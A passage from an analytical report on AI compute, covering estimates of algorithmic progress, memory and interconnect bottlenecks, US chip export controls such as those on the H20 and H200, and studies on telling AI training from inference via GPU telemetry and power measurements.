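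Broader measures show the same shift. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a combined index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of RL. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one coding test that allows only five attempts and no external tools. Developers increased RL, reasoning length and computing power per answer at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

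### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then fitted this equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

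*k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, so algorithms account for slightly more than half of the increase.

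The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The equation leaves out the compute models use to answer questions. If a model scores higher because it reasons for longer, the gain counts as algorithmic even though the model's operator needs more chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but that each answer cost much more.

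A second estimate uses pretraining loss, which OpenAI published for 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI testing organisation METR, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital notes that measures of capability didn't accelerate as much.

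We can't tell from the loss figures alone whether better algorithms or larger training runs caused the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining in that period, then applied two years of research at once and caught up in scale. If so, part of the jump was a one-time effect.

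Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the strongest claim for algorithms, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, an amount of computation that about 32,500 H100s could perform in three months at 40% of peak speed. The figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but a reply to that post says the largest Claude models may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

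Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish also calls it essential, but thinks progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more algorithm research (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

### What a FLOP count misses

These measures can miss large gains from better data movement. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models with and without FlashAttention. Measured in FLOP, FlashAttention saved 6% in the smaller model and nothing in the larger one. But it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes in the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger one.

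Multi-query attention similarly saves almost no training FLOP, though it made decoding 12 times as fast in Shazeer's test. In the RL example, moving from an H100 to an H200 wouldn't change the FLOP count. Developers could use the time saved for more training, but in a FLOP count this would appear as extra compute rather than better use of the hardware.

Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute." *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this measure but acknowledges that it ignores the difference between work that chips can do in parallel and work they must do in sequence. It also treats algorithmic gains as equally large at every scale.

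### Do algorithmic gains depend on compute?

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with more compute. They tested several methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights, training each for 50,000 steps. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain, which is the baseline's compute divided by the compute the changed model needs to reach the same loss.

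| Change to the model | Expected type | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps values in a stable range | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode token positions | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
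| The three independent methods together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with scale, as expected. But the combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell by almost half, so they weren't independent of scale in this test. The test covered only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend, and it didn't include mixture of experts.

Some of the results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 versus 3.542), so by the paper's definition sparse attention's gain should be at least 1, not 0.96.

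Gundlach and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain each. Together, all the tested improvements over an LSTM had the same effect as using 7.9 times as much compute, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying the individual gains would suggest.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule both grew more valuable with scale. The transformer's advantage at equal FLOP increases with training compute. The Chinchilla rule is to train smaller models on more text, with about 20 tokens per weight. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the estimated gain at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated that the transformer accounted for only about 20% of nine years of gains.

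If most gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their estimates from very small models, and their measure of progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly improvement compared with ordinary transformers.

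Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that growth in compute probably inflates companies' own estimates of algorithmic progress only slightly, because they compare recent models. In an invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the measured gain is a factor of 3.3. If the company instead tests both sets of algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is a factor of 2.5, so most of it remains. Companies haven't published the data needed to check whether the inflation is small in practice.

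### Data movement and the largest training runs

A company with enough chips may still be unable to use them all in one training run. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a run could become before data movement made it inefficient. They assumed a three-month run, H100-generation hardware and batch sizes that grow only slowly. Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would spend much more time waiting for data, and a run above about 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible even at low efficiency.

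The limits arise because training steps have to happen in sequence. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the FLOP has ten times the weights and ten times the text. With the same batch size and deadline, it needs ten times as many steps, so each must take a tenth of the time. The run also spreads its work over 100 times as many chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix product and does less arithmetic for each byte it moves.

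The table illustrates this for H100s running at 40% of peak speed, with batches of 16 million tokens and 200 layers. The figures are simplified and are not the paper's. The last column divides the time for each step among the forward and backward passes through all the layers.

| Training FLOP | Weights | H100s needed | Time per step | Time per layer and pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 32,500 | 6.8 seconds | 17 ms |
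| 10²⁸ | 9 trillion | 3.2 million | 0.68 seconds | 1.7 ms |
| 10³¹ | 290 trillion | 3.2 billion | 0.02 seconds | 0.05 ms |

At 10³¹ FLOP, each layer would have about 54 microseconds to complete several matrix products and exchanges between chips. Each exchange has a latency of around 3 microseconds, which leaves little time for anything else.

These limits depend strongly on the assumptions. In this example, a batch ten times as large would allow a run to use 100 times the FLOP with the same time per layer. Halving the number of layers would allow four times the FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph likewise concluded that larger batches or shallower, wider models could permit much larger runs, if models still trained well with these changes. Training for longer would also raise the limits.

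Since 2024, NVIDIA has expanded its scale-up domains from 8 to 72 GPUs, which eases the bandwidth problem, and DiLoCo reduces traffic between distant sites. But neither removes the delay within each step, and DiLoCo doesn't shorten the sequence of steps that each copy of the model has to complete.

The largest change is that some frontier models have needed less compute than outsiders expected. The paper projected that developers would reach its first limit within about three years at the growth rates of the time. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, that rate would not reach 10²⁸ until around 2030, though companies with larger runs could reach it sooner.

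### Three scenarios to 2030

The effect on capabilities by 2030 depends partly on which resource is scarcest.

| Scarcest resource | Model size | Context length | Agents | Who can compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | large models are costly to store and run | long only with compressed or sparse caches | many per chip only if each has a small cache | services with many users |
| Arithmetic | many weights in total, few used per token | long texts are cheap to store but slow to read for the first time | cheap if they reuse old text | companies with the newest logic chips |
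| Links | best if the model fits in one scale-up domain | long if the cache fits there too | many independent agents, but fewer very fast ones | owners of large, tightly connected systems |

In this scenario, memory remains the bottleneck, as in 2026. If the trend since 2017 continues, the number of tokens that must share each read of the weights to keep the arithmetic units busy would rise from 456 on Rubin to about 770 by 2030. A model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token would then need to process about 25,000 sequences at once, and only large services have that many requests. Individuals could still run such models on cheaper machines with plenty of slow memory, but they would get few tokens per second.

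Memory factories now under construction could end the memory shortage by about 2028, while demand for advanced logic chips keeps growing. Arithmetic would then become the bottleneck, and developers would have less reason to compress caches or draft tokens that the model may reject. Decode would become cheaper relative to pretraining, prefill and the learning phase of RL. Older chips with added memory would stay useful for running models, as the H200 example suggests, so small companies could offer open models at competitive prices. Training a leading model would still require the newest chips.

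Slow links between chips would limit training and response speed before they limited model size. A rack of 72 B300s could hold about 37 trillion weights at 4.5 bits each if it stored no caches. But a training run across many racks would have to exchange data less often, and delays between chips would slow down an agent that has to finish a long task quickly. Companies could run thousands of separate agents more easily than they could speed up one. Training methods that exchange data less often would also let smaller groups pool their chips, though these groups' largest runs are still far behind those of leading companies.

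The first scenario seems most likely for the next two years, and the second becomes plausible after that. Links will probably matter most for the largest training runs and the fastest services. The scenarios can overlap, since RL needs memory to generate attempts and arithmetic to learn from them.

### Can algorithms keep avoiding bottlenecks?

Recent attention designs give the best reason to expect that algorithms can compensate for hardware bottlenecks. DeepSeek cut its models' cache per token 79-fold in less than two years, while memory bandwidth per chip has typically doubled over that length of time. Developers can also turn to other ways of improving models. When pretraining improved slowly at OpenAI, the company made most of its progress through RL and longer reasoning.

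But each method has a limit. Developers have already reduced many weights from 16 bits to 4, and they can't repeat that fourfold cut many times. A program can't exceed a chip's peak speed, and Hong and Kung's bound sets a minimum on traffic for ordinary matrix products. Many methods also depend on another resource being spare. Latent attention uses extra arithmetic and mixture of experts uses extra memory, so they help less if arithmetic, memory and links are all scarce.

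Finding new methods takes computing power too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI systems increased research labour tenfold and compute stayed fixed, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so this figure is only illustrative.

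Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that extra AI labour has so far roughly doubled the speed of research without compute becoming a bottleneck. This counts against the view that a lack of compute would stop such gains almost immediately, but Davidson thinks a shortage could still limit them later.

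## Which hardware measurements should rules on AI chips use?

Computing power affects how fast AI capabilities grow, so governments have begun to regulate it. Most of their rules are based on arithmetic, either the FLOP used to train a model or a chip's peak speed. These figures can mislead when memory or the links between chips are the bottleneck.

### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Training a model with 405 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model would be above the EU's threshold and below California's.

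The count of training FLOP depends on the model and its training text, so it stays the same whichever chips the developer uses. A developer can also estimate it before training starts. But it predicts a model's capabilities less well each year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a developer needs only 1/36 of the FLOP for the same capability after two years. According to Kaplan's post for Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most Claude models released in 2026 are below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

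FLOP counts also give little weight to memory-bound work. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, generating answers took 74% of the chip's time but only a quarter of the FLOP. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after its release, though longer reasoning can make the model more capable.

### Total processing performance

US export controls apply to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that licenses exports, rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

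TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that supports several number formats is rated by its highest result. The H100 gets about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. Rubin gets 64,000 at 16 bits but 140,000 at 4 bits, so its rating is 140,000.

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic and link speed. NVIDIA kept the H100's arithmetic, slowed its links and sold the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on links. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The limit falls to 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without this lower limit, a company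 could avoid the main one by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory and full-speed links.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink, each direction (GB/s) | 16-bit balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 200 | 295 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 450 | 37 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 450 | 295 |
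| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 450 | 206 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 8.0 | 900 | 312 |

A lower tier of controls begins at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of the H20's density, and the H20 is 1.3% below that threshold. The table also shows that the H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200's memory is 43% faster.

### What the H20 can do

The H20 performs 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, about one seventh of the H100's speed. Training is mostly compute-bound, so a training run needs nearly seven times as many H20s to finish in the same time. In decode, how the two chips compare depends on the batch size. The table applies the roofline model to the 70-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights and arithmetic, ignoring the KV cache and memory capacity.

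| Sequences in the batch | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 1.19× |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 | 1.19× |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 | 1.0× |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 | 0.69× |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 | 0.15× |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the H20 has a 20% advantage over the H100 for inference. It called in 2025 for a ban on H20 exports to China. The estimate almost exactly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, so it should hold for memory-bound decode but not for large batches of short texts. With long texts, the KV cache keeps more of the work memory-bound, so the H20 stays ahead at larger batch sizes.

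How the chips compare also depends on the attention design. Grouped-query attention with eight heads per group takes about 2.0 nanoseconds per cached token per layer on an H20, compared with 2.4 on an H100. DeepSeek's latent attention takes 0.34 nanoseconds on the H100 but 1.9 on the H20, because its intensity of 242 FLOP per byte is far above the H20's balance point. It therefore loses most of its advantage over grouped-query attention on the H20, which NVIDIA made for China.

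IFP argued mainly that inference had become part of developing models, since companies use it to generate training data and run reinforcement learning. The earlier example supports this. An H20 has 96 GB of memory, so it could hold 21 of the 7,500-token answers, compared with eight on an H100. It would generate a token in 1.1 ms, compared with 3.0 ms on the H100. But learning from each token would take 7.1 ms instead of 1.1 ms, so H20s alone would be about half as fast as H100s overall. A company would do better to generate answers on H20s and train on a smaller number of faster chips.

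The choice of measure also changes the apparent size of a shipment. IFP described orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. That many H20s have as much 16-bit computing power as 195,000 H100s, but as much memory bandwidth as 1.55 million H100s.

### Memory controls and policy reversals

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of roughly 110 square millimetres reaches this at 220 GB/s, about a ninth of what HBM4 delivers, so the rule covers essentially all the HBM used in current AI chips. But it applies only to HBM sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for the whole chip, so China could still buy H20s with the same memory inside. IFP says that news of the plan leaked nearly six months early, and that Huawei used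 the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM.

IFP also argued that the H20 orders probably broke an older rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 quadrillion FLOP/s at 64 bits or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that threshold, so the buyers would have had to spread their orders over some 500 data centres to comply.

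The 64-bit part of this definition shows how a threshold can become outdated. About 1,500 H100s reach it, but it would take 83,000 B300s because their 64-bit arithmetic is much slower. The definition still works for AI chips only because it also has a 32-bit part.

In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. In July, the government said it would grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

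A BIS rule of January 2026 put that decision into practice. Exporters still need a licence, but if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS now judges applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 meets both conditions and the B200 meets neither. The rule loosened the controls, but it also made memory bandwidth a published criterion for whole chips.

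The policy was still in dispute at the end of 2026. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record*, reports that members of Congress were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also acknowledged under oath reports of chip smuggling, after a denial in 2025.

### Should the rules limit memory bandwidth?

IFP proposed two ways to cover chips like the H20. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the kinds of HBM it already controls as separate parts, or it could add a memory bandwidth limit for chips. The first option needs no new definitions but would also cover weak chips. The second lets officials adjust that limit as hardware improves. IFP also argued that because factories can't meet demand, every chip not made for China leaves capacity for American and allied buyers.

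Critics of tight limits, including Huang, argue that the limits push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in this argument, but some recent results support it. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) covers MiniMax's report that M4 reaches 1,589 tokens per second per chip, as much as rival models achieve on NVIDIA's GB300. MiniMax moves the KV cache to solid-state drives to get around the shortage of HBM. *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (DIGITIMES, 2026) covers similar claims from another Chinese chipmaker, including some about long texts.

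Both sets of figures come from the companies. MiniMax's figures also compare different models, so a smaller cache or fewer active weights could account for much of the result. Still, cheap storage can replace some HBM. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300s with 512 coding sessions at once. Adding shared solid-state storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier computation, because the old caches no longer fitted in HBM. Drives are too slow to read the cache from at every decode step, so they relieve a shortage of HBM capacity more than a shortage of bandwidth.

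A few fast Chinese chips also don't make up for low production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as NVIDIA, and think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, including chips China makes itself. These estimates suggest that export controls still limit how much computing power China can add, even if they also encourage substitutes. We can't tell how far Huawei would have come without the controls.

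Another objection is that bandwidth limits mainly affect commercial use. The same decode work serves a chatbot's customers and generates answers for reinforcement learning, and an export rule can't separate the two. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the controls. Limiting arithmetic is the better choice if the aim is only to slow the training of new models, but the rules have to cover memory if the aim is also to limit how many AI agents a country can run.

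### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index models how fast each chip handles a fixed agent workload and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this measure, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic. A B300 in a group of eight has about half the capacity of a GB300 in a group of 72, or about 13 times that of an H100.

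Memory capacity can explain much of such a gap. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB for KV caches, while eight B300s have 2,304 GB and leave 1,804 GB. The newer server can process 12.9 times as many sequences at once. Each decode step takes 36 ms instead of 24 because the chips read more data, so memory-bound throughput rises 8.5-fold, even without faster arithmetic. If the weights took up only 100 GB, the gain would be only 2.7-fold. Any such index therefore depends heavily on the model used to calculate it.

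Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales. Capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If both rates lasted two years, a government that tracked only 8-bit capacity would record about a sevenfold increase, while capacity for agent work would have grown 21-fold. The growth figure for agent work is less certain than the 8-bit figure because it comes from a model of chip performance.

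Throughput also depends on how an operator uses the hardware. Nexithon Technologies cites tests in which NVIDIA's 72-GPU Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 tokens per second with five. Each user got 32 tokens per second in the first case and 161 in the second. Anyone who rates hardware by tokens per second therefore has to specify the response speed for each user as well as the model.

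### Tracking each architecture separately

Another proposal is to track GPUs, SRAM chips, wafer-sized chips and processing-in-memory chips separately instead of looking for a single scale. For each type, analysts would record what currently limits it in design, manufacturing and use, then estimate what would happen if that limit went away. For example, GPUs might be short of HBM, while SRAM chips are short of memory capacity, so each model needs many of them.

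NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip shows why this could help. Its TPP is about 9,800, and it reads its memory at 150 TB/s, 31 times as fast as an H200. But that memory is SRAM, and the January rule counts only DRAM bandwidth. Judged on TPP and DRAM bandwidth alone, the Groq 3 would qualify for the more lenient review, even though it is built for very fast decode.

Tracking each class of chip separately seems better suited to forecasting than to law. Officials would have to decide which class a chip belongs to, and some products, such as the Groq 3 rack, already mix two types of memory. Companies would also have a reason to design for the class with the loosest limits.

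### How each measure would age

| Measure | If memory became plentiful | If links became the main limit | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | the count stays the same | the count stays the same | better algorithms, longer reasoning |
| TPP | a better guide to inference | overrates poorly connected chips | slow arithmetic with fast memory |
| DRAM bandwidth | a worse guide to inference | overrates poorly connected chips | SRAM |
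| HBM in the package | covers many chips of little concern | no information about links | other kinds of memory |
| Inference index | needs recalculating for the new chips | already includes links | tuning chips to the assumed workload |
| Separate tracking | analysts update the affected types | analysts update the affected types | mixed designs |

An index with a fixed workload can go out of date even if the hardware doesn't change. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the amount of arithmetic needed relative to memory bandwidth and capacity varies substantially between kinds of agent work, such as chatbots and programs that operate a computer. DeepSeek's 79-fold cut in cache size would also change the ranking of chips by making extra memory less valuable.

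Using several limits makes a rule harder to outgrow, but its reach depends on whether a chip must exceed all of them or just one. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits, so NVIDIA only had to bring its chips under one. A rule that applied to chips exceeding any one limit on arithmetic, memory bandwidth or links would have covered both the H800 and the H20. However, such a rule would also cover more harmless products, and officials would have to define, test and update three limits instead of one.

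Memory bandwidth is easy to add to the rules because manufacturers already publish it, and counting SRAM as well as DRAM would cover chips like Groq's. The inference index would be harder to write into law, since a chip's score depends partly on how the buyer connects it after export. Officials could instead use the index to decide where to set the simpler limits and when to revise them.

IFP also recommends verifying where chips are, a check that doesn't depend on the bottleneck. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 ms proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. BIS could offer easier export terms for chips with this feature. Checking location would help against smuggling but wouldn't show what the chips are computing.

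## Can monitors still tell training from inference?

Some proposed agreements on AI depend on knowing what chips are used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, but people could keep using existing AI systems. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would first establish whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would also let developers serve existing models while frontier research stops.

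Monitors try to tell training from inference on the assumption that training creates new capabilities, while inference only uses those a model already has. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) objects that capability increasingly comes from inference, through longer reasoning and software that lets a model act as an agent. Even a monitor that told the two apart perfectly would therefore miss some of the growth in capabilities.

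### Why the traces differ

Training repeats a fixed cycle in which the chips run the forward and backward passes, exchange gradients and update the weights. Decode on a busy server has no such cycle because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

| Work | Usual bottleneck | Power draw | Memory use | Traffic between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: forward and backward passes | arithmetic | high | about 16 bytes per weight throughout the run | large exchanges at regular intervals |
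| Training: weight update | memory bandwidth | brief dip | rewrites the stored values for every weight | little |
| Prefill | arithmetic | high, in bursts | KV cache fills quickly | large if several chips share the model |
| Decode | memory bandwidth | lower and irregular | KV cache grows token by token | small and frequent if several chips share the model |

### Readings from the chip's own sensors

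NVIDIA GPUs continuously report readings such as power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine such readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as scientific simulations and video processing (one of the paper's tables lists only 16 in this last group).

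Their classifier, a random forest of 400 decision trees, labels each 30-second window using 166 statistics, such as how regularly the power rises and falls. On runs excluded from its training data, it labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows, and 97.4% of the windows it flagged as training were training. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of non-training windows.

That last figure would be a problem in a large data centre. A GPU that runs inference all day produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at this rate the classifier would raise about 88 false alarms per GPU per day. The true number would vary, since the errors probably cluster in certain workloads. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before each alarm, but would then miss more training.

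The researchers had disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else. When they withheld one type of disguise at a time from the classifier's examples, its accuracy on the withheld type averaged 92.2% but was only 43% for the hardest type. The tests used at most eight GPUs at a time and did not include servers handling many users at once, which is how companies run most commercial inference.

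### Measurements from outside the chip

A chip's own readings pass through software that its operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

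The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip's current briefly drops. Training is mostly compute-bound, but this step is memory-bound. For each weight, the chip reads and rewrites about 16 bytes and performs only a dozen or so operations, or less than 1 FLOP per byte, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier detected at least 99% of three types it had not been trained on and 48–88% of a fourth. Also checking for the dip in current raised the detection rate for the fourth type to at least 98%.

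Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and gave the monitor no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records that work, and the monitor flags anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

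The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second training windows, including disguised training. On the test day, it caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and spent less than half an hour on decode. With so little data, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 false alarms per hour of decode. The test day included no declared prefill.

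A meter for a whole facility would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter. In their model, training repeats its cycle about once a second, and power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange data. The cycle's speed varies as chips overheat or network links become congested. Their detector therefore divides five minutes of readings into 16-second frames and looks for a strong rhythm that shifts only gradually from one frame to the next.

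It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of them when the cycle was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. These results are less certain than the single-GPU measurements because the researchers had no power data from a real facility and did not check their model of inference against measurements.

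### Prefill already resembles training

Rahman and Tajdari measured some of the overlap between training and inference. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 of them (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed memory-bound. They chose the configurations to probe difficult cases, so 35% is not an estimate for commercial inference. But the overlap shows that intensity alone can't identify training, which is why their classifier also uses changes over time.

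Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One, which had learned from both ordinary and disguised training, labelled all the declared prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one hidden training run. The two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain part of the result. Kimpson also trained a classifier with prefill among its examples. It mislabelled only 4% of the prefill, but it was tested on the same recordings it had learned from. A monitor therefore seems able to distinguish prefill from training, but only if it has examples of both.

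Prefill may also become a larger share of inference, since AI agents read far more text than they write. Some companies now run prefill on separate chips. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a group of servers doing only prefill, or processing a large batch of stored requests, could produce a regular cycle like that of training. Nobody has yet measured this at a real facility.

### Newer algorithms could blur the traces further

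Several methods process more tokens for each read of the weights, so decode becomes compute-bound with fewer users. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on an H100, a service with 60 simultaneous users would be memory-bound with ordinary decode but compute-bound with text diffusion or with speculative decoding that drafts four tokens. Switching to either method would probably raise the service's power draw towards that of prefill. This is an inference from the calculation, and none of the monitoring studies tested it.

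Latent attention reached 62% of an H100's peak speed in decode, but that test timed only the attention step. In a complete model such as DeepSeek-V3, the experts stay memory-bound unless the batch is very large, so decode as a whole may still look different from training. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included DeepSeek-V3, but their accuracy figures combine all the models. Newer recurrent designs probably matter less for now, since even Mamba-3's more arithmetic-heavy version stays far below the H100's balance point.

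Even if decode became compute-bound, it would still have no backward pass, weight update or gradient exchange. Monitors that detect these should stay useful longer than those that identify training by high power draw or high arithmetic intensity.

Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from inference, because generating practice answers is the same operation as answering a customer. In the earlier example, one H100 would spend about three minutes generating eight answers and then about one minute training on them. A monitor that classifies activity in short windows should recognise the training phase but would label the generation phase as inference. This is also an extrapolation, since none of the studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads.

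Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues more generally that training and inference may become too similar for regulators to rely on the distinction. This is a forecast, and apart from the resemblance between prefill and training, most of the evidence for it is still indirect.

### Combining several signals

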